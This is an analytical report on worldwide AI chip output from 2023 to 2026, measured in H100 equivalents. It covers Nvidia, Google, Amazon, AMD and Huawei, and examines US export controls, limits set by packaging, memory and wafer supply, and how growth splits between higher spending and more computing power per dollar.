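American export rules have affected the number of H100e far more by limiting the speed of chips sold to China than by stopping sales. Nvidia's first chips designed to comply with the rules, the A800 and H800, count for as many H100e as the A100 and H100 respectively. The US government banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia began shipping the much slower H20 in February 2024.

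The H20 made up a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in 2024 and around 13% of its sales by value, but only 4% of the computing power it sold. The number of H20s sold is fairly certain compared with other figures in this data. Epoch AI estimates 963,000, and Reuters reported that analysts put the figure at about 1 million, with revenue of over $12 billion.

There are two ways to estimate how much computing power the speed limit removed. The first is based on spending. If Chinese buyers had spent the same money on H100s, they would have received about 415,000 H100e instead of 144,000, adding 5% to the world's sales in 2024. The second is based on factory capacity. The H20 is a downgraded Hopper, and each one probably used about as much capacity as an H100. If capacity was limiting Nvidia's sales and it had sold all of those chips at full speed, to any buyer, the gain would have been about 820,000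 H100e, or 16%.

The outright ban on the H20 in April 2025 had much less effect. Nvidia's sales of the chip fell from 362,000 in the first quarter to 17,000 in the third. This was a loss of about 50,000 H100e a quarter, at a time when the industry was selling nearly 4 million H100e a quarter.

The H200 could have made a bigger difference, because it counts as a full H100e. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly planned to sell China 2 million H200-class chips, with 700,000 coming from inventory and 1.3 million to be made in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The inventory alone equaled more than 3% of the world's stock, and sales data don't include unsold chips.

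The plan stalled. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that Nvidia gave up waiting for regulators in March 2026 and moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next-generation chip, Rubin. Since Dean expected a Rubin to have about 2.5 times as much computing power per unit of silicon as a Hopper chip such as the H200, the switch probably increased the world's total computing power from AI chips. Nvidia still shipped its first H200s to China later in the year.

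### Rubin and the quarter to October 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. That included $107.6 billion from its data-center business, up 110%. The quarter was the first with revenue from Nvidia's Rubin chip, which the company sells in a 72-chip rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Rubin revenue at $20 billion.

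Without Rubin, data-center revenue would have been $87.6 billion, slightly less than the $89.0 billion that Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) lists for the previous quarter. Rubin therefore accounted for all of the growth, which is consistent with Blackwell sales having leveled off while customers waited for Rubin.

Revenue can be roughly converted to H100e. In the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia had $51.2 billion of data-center revenue and sold about 2.5 million H100e, based on the daily rate in Epoch AI's table for that October. That is around $20,000 per H100e, including networking equipment. At this ratio, $107.6 billion corresponds to 5.3 million H100e. If Rubin gave buyers 30% more computing power per dollar, in line with the usual yearly gain, the total was about 5.6 million, up 28% from the previous quarter. The industry-wide trend since 2024 is 26% per quarter.

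This estimate would be too high if Nvidia had raised its prices. Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to change its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. From then on, revenue may grow faster than the number of chips, and estimates based on revenue would be too high unless they adjust for prices.

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, excluding China, in the quarter to January 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*), exactly twice its forecast for the same quarter a year before. It has also taken on commitments to suppliers and customers worth $540 billion, according to Shilov, while the products it sold in the latest quarter cost it roughly $29 billion. The commitments can't be converted into a number of chips, because they cover several kinds of obligation and probably several years. But they make it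 unlikely that Nvidia is planning for a fall in shipments.

### Google's TPUs

Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's revenue that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on TPUs in 2024. That bought about 2.2 million chips, up from about 1 million in 2023. The chips' total computing power grew faster, from 190,000 to 730,000 H100 equivalents, because the small v5e fell from 78% of the chips to 66% and the larger v5p and newer v6e gained share.

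Since then, the number of chips has been a poor measure of Google's growth. The table adds Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 to the earlier quarterly data.

| Quarter | TPUs shipped | Computing power, in H100e | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2023 | 260,000 | 0.05 million | 0.2 |
| Q3 2024 | 560,000 | 0.18 million | 0.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 780,000 | 0.80 million | 1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | about 485,000 | about 1.0 million | 2.1 |
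| Q3 2026 | about 800,000 | 2.0 million | 2.5 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs shipped per quarter hardly changed, while their computing power grew 2.5-fold. Most of the gain came from replacing the v6e (0.93 H100e) with the v7 (2.3 H100e). The average of 2.5 H100e per chip suggests that some chips were more powerful than the v7. This fits with CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i in the quarter that ended in early August.

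Broadcom's forecasts offer a rough check on Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives the company's forecast of $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the quarter to early November 2026. If custom chips make up 65% to 70% of that and Google accounts for 78% of custom chip revenue, the share that the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, TPUs bring in $11 billion to $12 billion. At $12,000 each, that is 900,000 to 1 million chips. This estimate should be somewhat higher than Epoch AI's because it covers a slightly later period and revenue was rising.

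The calculation has become less reliable as Broadcom has gained customers. A year earlier, Broadcom had expected $6.2 billion of AI chip revenue for the same quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025), so the forecast has grown 3.5-fold, much faster than TPU computing power. A forecaster who assumed that TPU output grew as fast as Broadcom's revenue would have overestimated TPU output. Broadcom now also ships TPUs for Anthropic and chips that OpenAI and Meta designed, and each buyer may pay a different price.

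### From four million to three million

Forecasts of Google's output for 2026 first rose and then fell. The research firm SemiAnalysis noticed very large increases in TPU orders in August 2025. Google was preparing to sell the chips to other companies, and Anthropic alone wanted at least a million. In January 2026, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) raised its forecast for custom chips, partly because Google and Amazon planned to expand.

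According to CNAS, by May analysts had cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of a shortage of advanced packaging. If the million chips cut were v7s, the reduction amounts to 2.3 million H100e, or about 7% of what the industry will sell in 2026 if the recent trend holds.

Even three million may be hard to reach. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters together. If it shipped 500,000 in the first quarter, as it did in the second, reaching three million would take 1.2 million in the fourth, 50% more than in the third. Reaching four million would take 2.2 million. Comparing the forecast with shipments is a little unfair, because the forecast was for production, and chips that TSMC packages in December will count as shipments only in 2027.

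The analysts who cut their forecasts were therefore right about the direction, but the cut was relative to a plan for even faster growth. Google's shipments in H100e still more than doubled in the year to the third quarter.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's figure of just over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips replaced Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million. Amazon said in February 2026 that this many chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running. The figure also seems to be for early February, not the end of December. These two ambiguities would bias the figure in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests that they could add an error of perhaps 10%.

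Satellite evidence still points to a higher number than Amazon's. Epoch AI re-estimated Amazon's fleet from the two large sites for Anthropic, using more careful assumptions about their share of the fleet, and got 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range, probably because the sites make up a larger share of the fleet than Epoch AI assumed.

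A Trainium2 chip equals about two-thirds of an H100e, so 1.4 million chips equal 0.94 million H100e. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis chart to divide the 1.4 million chips by period, which gives around 300,000 in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half.

Amazon's other chips are harder to count. Estimates of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips delivered in 2024 run from 200,000 to 1 million, but even a million would add less than 0.2 million H100e to Amazon's total. Trainium3 could add more. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year, but Amazon has said only that the chip was in use and selling well. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its February 2026 estimate, so its total for Amazon may be too low.

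### AMD and Huawei

AMD sold about 0.55 million H100e in 2024, mostly as MI300X chips, including 205,000 in the fourth quarter. By the second quarter of 2025, its quarterly sales had halved to 105,000. The US government had blocked exports of the chip AMD made for China, which led to an $800 million charge, and demand for the MI325X was weak because it competed with Nvidia's B200. The MI350 series brought AMD's sales back to 203,000 in the third quarter, about the same as three quarters earlier, while the industry's sales had roughly doubled over that period.

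Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped 400,000 910B chips and 50,000 of the more powerful 910C in 2024, followed by 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. Measured in H100e, the total almost tripled, from 0.18 million to 0.53 million. Estimates for 2025 differ widely. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely in China. Huawei also used dies from TSMC and imported memory until the US government tightened its rules. Bloomberg's figure for the 910C was 300,000, half of Epoch AI's, which is based on a more detailed estimate by SemiAnalysis.

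Epoch AI has since added a second Chinese designer, Cambricon, whose annual report gives production and sales figures. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, up from 25,000 the year before. Each chip is about a quarter of an H100e, so the 2025 sales come to under 30,000 H100e. Cambricon's reported target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, but even that would be well under 1% of the world's sales in H100e if the chips are like the current model.

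### Did forecasts that watched only Nvidia miss growth elsewhere?

| Designer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 64% | 65% |
| Google | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 14% | 21% |
| Amazon | | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8% | 5% |
| AMD | | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% | 5% |
| Huawei | | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3% | 4% |

*Sales in millions of H100e. The split between Google and AMD in the last quarter of 2025 is approximate.*

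Nvidia's share hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Google's rose by about seven percentage points, while AMD and Amazon together lost about nine. A forecaster who correctly predicted Nvidia's growth and assumed the other companies would grow at the same rate would have been almost exactly right about the world total. This would have been partly luck, since Google's sales quadrupled and AMD's grew by about a third.

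Nvidia's share of the computing power added by Nvidia and Google together fell from 85% in 2023 to 82% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. It was about 72% in the third quarter of 2026, assuming Nvidia sold as much computing power per dollar of revenue as a year earlier. From 2023 to 2025, Nvidia's sales of computing power grew 8-fold and the two companies' combined sales grew 9-fold, so a forecast that applied Nvidia's growth to the combined total would have been about 11% too low after two years.

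Counting only Nvidia's chips leads to a much larger error. The other designers sold about 4.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2025, about 50% more than Nvidia sold in 2024.

Forecasters often measure the market in dollars, which makes Google's and Amazon's own chips easy to overlook. Google paid Broadcom around $12 billion for TPUs in 2025, about 8% of the roughly $150 billion that buyers paid for Nvidia's AI chips, but those TPUs had a third as much computing power as the Nvidia chips. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e) of computing power and a Trainium2 about $6,000, compared with $17,000 for an Nvidia B300. The TPU and Trainium prices leave out much of the design work, which Google and Amazon pay for themselves. When a hyperscaler moves a billion dollars of its budget from Nvidia to its own chips, the world's stock of AI computing power grows faster even though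 spending stays the same.

Epoch AI finds that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its custom chips, called TPUs. The five largest hyperscalers' combined share of the world's total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

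## Packaging, memory and wafers as limits on output

When packaging, memory or logic wafers are scarce, a chip designer can get more only by outbidding someone else, and total output of AI chips depends on how fast suppliers expand.

### Packaging capacity and its forecasts

Analysts measure TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in CoWoS wafers a month. A CoWoS wafer holds the interposers on which TSMC mounts dies and memory, and is separate from the logic wafers that the dies come from. TSMC does not publish its capacity, so the figures below for 2023 to 2025 are industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, and those for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts made in 2026.

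| End of year | Capacity, in wafers a month | Earlier plans and forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | more than double the previous level |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 80,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 | 90,000; 100,000; 140,000 to 150,000 |
| 2027 | 170,000 to 200,000 or more | 155,000 |

TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity faster than it had planned. In 2023 it planned to more than double capacity by the end of 2024, and capacity grew about 2.6-fold. In May 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported the company's next plan. Growth of 60% a year from the end of 2023 would have brought capacity to about 59,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, but TSMC passed that level in 2025.

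Press reports from late 2024 were closer, though their forecasts differed. TechPowerUp reported a forecast of 80,000 for 2025, about 14% above the middle of the later estimate. For 2026, TechSpot reported that capacity could reach 140,000 to 150,000, while TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gave 90,000. The higher forecast now looks more accurate, since TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts capacity in 2026 at 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 at other packaging companies that work with TSMC.

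Analysts kept raising their forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 100,000 to at least 120,000 to 130,000 (iTiger, *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*). In March 2026, KGI raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 (*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, 2026). KGI still expected TSMC to fall far short of demand because land, trained staff and cleanrooms were scarce. Four months later, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported market talk of an even higher figure.

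These estimates help explain why Dean's forecast of 1.65-fold annual growth for *AI 2027* was too low. Capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025 and is on course to do so again in 2026. Most of the gap comes from his allowance for manufacturing difficulty, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that almost no packages were failing.

### From packaging wafers to H100e

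The computing power that a CoWoS wafer yields depends on the size of the packages. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a rough conversion takes four steps:

1. Dean's figures for the H100 imply a die of about 814 square millimeters. A Blackwell has two dies of about that size and eight HBM stacks, each 11 millimeters square. Together they need a rectangle of about 52 by 53 millimeters.
2. A 300-millimeter wafer with a 3-millimeter unusable edge has room for 17 such rectangles, or about 16 after allowing for margins.
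3. At a yield of 98%, 10,000 wafers produce about 157,000 working chips.
4. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 390,000 H100e.

An extra 10,000 packaging wafers a month can add as much as 4.7 million H100e a year if enough dies and memory are available. By the same geometric estimate, about 30 H100s fit on a wafer, so the switch to Blackwell raised the computing power from each packaging wafer by about a third.

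The conversion can also be used to check the estimate that the industry will sell about 30 million H100e in 2026. Sales in 2025 came to 13.8 million H100e from roughly 600,000 packaging wafers, or 23 H100e per wafer. This is well below the 39 per wafer for Blackwells, because many wafers went to weaker chips and some chips remained unsold. Chips sold in 2026 would be packaged from about November 2025 to October 2026. If capacity rose steadily toward 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could process about 1.1 million wafers in that time, and sales of 30 million H100e would require 27 per wafer. That seems plausible now that Blackwells and Google's TPU v7 have replaced most of the weaker chips.

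### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI's component model estimates what share of the world's supply of packaging, memory and advanced logic Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. Comparing the three shares gives a better indication of which input is scarcest than packaging capacity alone.

The model starts with the number of chips sold in each quarter and shifts the use of parts back in time. For example, it assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory for a quarter's sales to the quarter before. It then adds chips that the companies made but had not sold. To estimate these, Epoch AI divides the value of Nvidia's inventory by the cost of making each chip, about $3,480 for an H200. Finally, it converts chips into parts:

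packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The model handles logic wafers the same way, with an additional factor for the share of dies that work. For memory, it multiplies the gigabytes in each chip by a price per gigabyte and allows for memory lost in failed packages.

Unsold chips can take up a lot of packaging capacity. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US government banned their sale to China in April 2025. Based on what they cost to make, that was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches other reports. At about 30 chips per wafer, they used around 22,000 packaging wafers, or a sixth of one quarter's capacity. According to Epoch AI, much of that packaging happened between December 2024 and February 2025, when packaging was scarcest.

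Epoch AI's main published estimate is that the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production that year. In a more detailed version of its model, the shares are about 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

Epoch AI's annual figures are fairly close to outside estimates. J.P. Morgan estimates AMD's packaging wafers in 2025 at 52,000, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. For Google, J.P. Morgan's estimate is 96,000 and Epoch AI's is 81,000, but J.P. Morgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers, which may include chips for other customers.

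A high share is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, particularly for memory. Epoch AI compares packaging use with TSMC's capacity, so a share near 100% means that hardly any capacity was left. But it compares HBM use with HBM sales, and since almost all HBM goes into AI chips, the largest designers of those chips would buy most of it even if the memory makers had idle factories. Better evidence that HBM was scarce is that, according to Epoch AI, all three suppliers were effectively sold out and customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

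### Why HBM strains the memory industry

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. CNAS reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. Each layer has less room for storage because part of it holds the vertical wiring and a much wider connection to the processor. Stacking also causes losses, because a single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, 89% of 12-layer stacks will work, but only 85% of 16-layer stacks.

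Memory makers that switch wafers to HBM give up much more ordinary DRAM than they gain in HBM. The 288 gigabytes of HBM in a B300 take the place of roughly 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

AI chips also need more memory with each generation. The B200 has 192 gigabytes and the B300 has 288, although both count as 2.5 H100e. The HBM in 100 B200s is enough for only 67 B300s, so the same memory supports a third fewer H100e when used in B300s. A forecast that assumes a fixed amount of memory per H100e would miss this.

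Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% (48% to 56%) of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% (60% to 67%) in late 2025, with ranges that reflect only uncertainty about memory costs. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

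### Memory prices

Ordinary memory became scarce next. According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and prices of flash memory, which is used for long-term storage, rose more than 300%. In June 2026, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reported that shortages had spread from HBM to nearly all types of memory.

Counterpoint Research estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. This shows how little memory makers could expand output in the short run, even when prices rose sharply. The 4% probably understates their efforts, though, because every wafer they moved to HBM reduced the total number of gigabytes.

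Prices have since risen more slowly. TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for conventional DRAM will rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that shortages were getting worse as manufacturers restricted shipments, so slower price rises don't necessarily mean that memory is easier to get.

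HBM may also become a larger part of the cost of an AI chip. TrendForce expects the next generation, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the HBM for a chip with as much memory as a B300 would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

High memory prices make data-center spending a poor guide to the number of chips. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows by half. This implies that for every $100 they spend in 2026, spending on logic, networking, buildings and power would fall from $53 to $48 in 2027, or by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 70% revenue growth that Nvidia expects, unless much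 of the extra revenue goes to memory makers. The 68% is probably too high, but even a smaller rise in memory's share would mean that each dollar of capital spending buys fewer chips.

### How logic wafers became scarce

In April 2025, Dean judged that logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production over the next three years. He estimated that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's output from its 5-nanometer manufacturing process and its newer 3-nanometer process. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, he expected it to need no more than about 40% of capacity by 2027. He also cited reports that these production lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity.

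He was right about the spare capacity, but it disappeared within a year. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100% or more from late 2025, and that TSMC delayed maintenance to get more output. Epoch AI's estimates fit this. It estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each generation by an assumed price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer. This gives 244,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2025 and 400,000 in the fourth. If 244,000 was 70% of capacity, full capacity was about 350,000, so TSMC could have made most of the extra wafers with equipment it already had.

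AI chips' share of advanced wafers stayed well within Dean's limit, but he did not account for growth in other demand. Epoch AI's figures imply that world output of 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer wafers rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. The four AI chip designers' use rose from roughly 180,000 to 380,000, so they took only about 15% of the added output. Phones and computers took much of the rest, as did other chips for AI data centers, such as networking chips and ordinary processors. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors, whose designers are nearly all TSMC customers. The 10% to 12% share therefore understates how much AI contributed to the shortage.

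The average share of wafers used for AI chips also doesn't show which production line the chips need. In the last quarter of 2025, the world produced about 640,000 5-nanometer wafers and 445,000 3-nanometer wafers. Suppose AI chips used 110,000 of them, or 10%. If the next generation of chips moved entirely to 3 nanometers, it would need a quarter of that line's output, even though the average share would still be 10%. If orders then doubled, AI chips would need half of the line but only 20% of the total. With phone makers already using the other 75%, the line could not fill those orders, even if 5-nanometer machines stood idle. Designers can't simply move a chip back to 5 nanometers, because they design each chip for a particular manufacturing process.

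The actual shift was in the same direction but more gradual. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process in the 5-nanometer family, while Google's TPU v7, AMD's MI350 and Nvidia's Rubin use 3-nanometer processes. In July 2026, TSMC said it was converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and planned three more 3-nanometer factories. The first to open will probably be its second Arizona factory, which TSMC has brought forward to the third quarter of 2027 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

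Wafer supply limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2026, but that supply was growing fast. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 3-nanometer chips accounting for 33% of wafer revenue. If wafers made up about 85% of total revenue, TSMC earned roughly $13 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, twice as much as a year earlier. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but most of it probably came from extra wafers.

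### Which part limited output in each year

Packaging was the main limit on output in 2023, according to CNAS. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that packaging, HBM and advanced logic have all been in tight supply since that year. The two accounts are compatible because several inputs can be in tight supply at once, while only the scarcest sets total output.

Packaging remained the main limit in 2024, though its effect probably varied over the year. In May, Shilov wrote that TSMC was barely meeting demand. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 82% of packaging capacity over the year, and it estimates that the four designers used 98% in the last quarter. The four used only about two-thirds of the HBM sold in 2024, but the rest was not necessarily available to them. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them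 about 7 million stacks in December. That was enough for about 1.75 million of Huawei's 910B chips, which use four stacks each.

CNAS says that electricity for data centers was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025. Packaging could also have been short in those years, because a lack of power limits the number of chips running more directly than the number sold.

In early 2025, the four designers used 99% of packaging capacity. This fell to 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Epoch AI concludes that HBM replaced packaging as the main limit, with the four designers accounting for 97% of HBM sales in the last quarter.

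The change may not have been so clear-cut, for two reasons. First, TSMC uses several versions of CoWoS, and the one for Blackwell stayed scarce in mid-2025 while stocks of an older version built up. As with logic wafers, the shortage on the most important line was not visible in the average. Second, Nvidia was buying HBM before it needed it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, it added about $1 billion of unused HBM to its inventory in the last quarter, or 9% of that quarter's HBM sales. Memory was probably a tighter limit for Nvidia's competitors than for Nvidia, whose share of HBM purchases rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025.

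Sources disagree about what most limits output in 2026. In May, CNAS ranked logic wafers and memory as the tightest constraints and cited SemiAnalysis's view that packaging was "tight but easing". Wei said in January that TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck, but in July he said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that all three were still in short supply. In October, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) still described packaging as one of the tightest parts of the supply chain.

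Sources disagree about the bottleneck partly because buyers differ, and a company that has secured one component in advance will notice a shortage of another. An OpenAI executive named memory as the bottleneck in March, while analysts blamed packaging when they cut their forecasts for Google's chips.

More wafers also require more packaging. A 3-nanometer wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's. If 70% of them work, they make 21 two-die chips, which take up about 1.3 packaging wafers. Morgan Stanley raised its packaging forecast by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month after TSMC decided to add 20,000 wafers at 3 nanometers. By this calculation, those would need about 26,000 packaging wafers, so nearly all the new packaging capacity would go to the new wafers, leaving little to relieve the existing shortage.

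Prices don't show which part was scarcest, because the suppliers set them differently. Memory prices rose several-fold in a year, while TSMC was considering an increase of up to 20% for packaging. Wei said that TSMC's customers could not survive a four- or fivefold price increase and that he wanted them to succeed. TSMC instead rations its capacity among customers, so a severe shortage of wafers or packaging may barely raise prices. The evidence suggests that in 2026 wafers and memory limited output for most of the industry, while packaging remained scarce enough to hold back some companies, including Google.

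## Growth split into higher spending and more computing power per dollar

The industry sells more computing power when buyers spend more on chips or get more computing power per dollar. Higher spending accounted for nearly all of the growth in 2024, about half in 2025, and most of it in the first half of 2026.

### How the split works

Computing power bought equals spending multiplied by computing power per dollar, so their growth factors multiply too:

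growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Spending grew 1.77-fold and price-performance 1.62-fold, so computing power grew about 2.86-fold. The increases of 77% and 62% sum to 139%, but computing power rose 186%. The other 47 percentage points come from the extra dollars also buying chips at the better price, so they can't be attributed to either cause alone.

Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum:

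ln 2.86 = ln 1.77 + ln 1.62, or 1.05 = 0.57 + 0.48

Spending's share of the growth is then 0.57 / 1.05, or 54%, and price-performance has the other 46%.

### The split from 2023 to 2026

The quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 lists the computing power and cost of each chip sold. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

| Chips covered | Period | Computing power, in H100e | Spending | Cost per H100e |
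| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and Google | 2023 | 1.29 million | $32.1 billion | $24,900 |
| Nvidia and Google | 2024 | 4.05 million | $93.7 billion | $23,100 |
| All designers | Q3 2024 | 1.36 million | $28.9 billion | $21,300 |
| All designers | Q3 2025 | 3.89 million | $51.2 billion | $13,100 |

The first comparison covers only Nvidia and Google because the data for other designers begin in 2024.

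| Comparison | Computing power | Spending | Price-performance | Spending's share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to 2024, Nvidia and Google | 3.14× | 2.92× | 1.08× | 94% |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025, all designers | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.62× | 54% |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026, all designers | about 2.1× | about 1.9× | about 1.1× | about 90% |

The January table still includes the overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In the second comparison, correcting it only lowers spending growth from 1.77-fold to 1.74-fold and price-performance growth from 1.62-fold to 1.60-fold. Full-year totals give a similar result. Sales rose from 5.2 million to 13.8 million H100e, and spending rose from $120 billion to $196 billion in Epoch AI's later figures, so spending and price-performance each grew about 1.6-fold.

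The 2026 comparison is much rougher because Epoch AI's spending series ends in 2025, so Nvidia's revenue has to serve as a substitute. In the third quarter of 2025, buyers spent $50.9 billion on AI chips from all designers, almost the same as Nvidia's data-center revenue of $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended a month later. The totals were close because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, which happened to be worth about as much as the other designers' chips. Mujtaba reports data-center revenue of $75.2 billion for February to April 2026 in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*, and Nvidia reported $89.0 billion for the next quarter. Together, these figures suggest chip spending of about $164 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $85 billion a year earlier.

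Over the same period, half-yearly sales rose from about 5.5 million to 11 or 12 million H100e. Computing power per dollar therefore rose by only 3% to 13%. The true gain may be smaller, because spending on other companies' chips probably grew faster than spending on Nvidia's. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in the year to its third fiscal quarter, to $16.7 billion.

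### Why price-performance jumped and then stalled

The jump in 2025 came mainly from Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell chips. The table below uses the prices and ratings in Epoch AI's January data.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| H100, H200 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
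| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

During 2024, almost all of Nvidia's buyers were still getting Hopper chips, so their extra spending bought more chips with roughly the same computing power per dollar. Blackwell made up 20% of all AI chip spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. As buyers switched, the average cost of Nvidia's computing power fell from $27,700 per H100e in the third quarter of 2024 to $16,600 in the third quarter of 2025.

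Part of that fall came from the American ban on the H20, by far the worst value in the table, which had accounted for 14% of spending on Nvidia's chips in the third quarter of 2024. Without it, Nvidia's price-performance would have improved 1.51-fold instead of 1.67-fold, so the H20's disappearance explains about a fifth of Nvidia's gain on a logarithmic scale.

By 2026 the switch to Blackwell was nearly complete. Buyers were also moving from the B200 to the B300, which costs 16% more but has the same computing power when measured in H100e.

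Google's chips followed a similar pattern. The v6e gave about three times as much computing power per dollar as the v5e, which contributed to growth in 2025. The v7 is 2.5 times as powerful as the v6e but costs almost three times as much, so it gives slightly less computing power per dollar. At these prices, the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of Google's TPUs in the year to the third quarter of 2026 came entirely from higher spending, even though the number of chips hardly changed.

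### How far to trust the split

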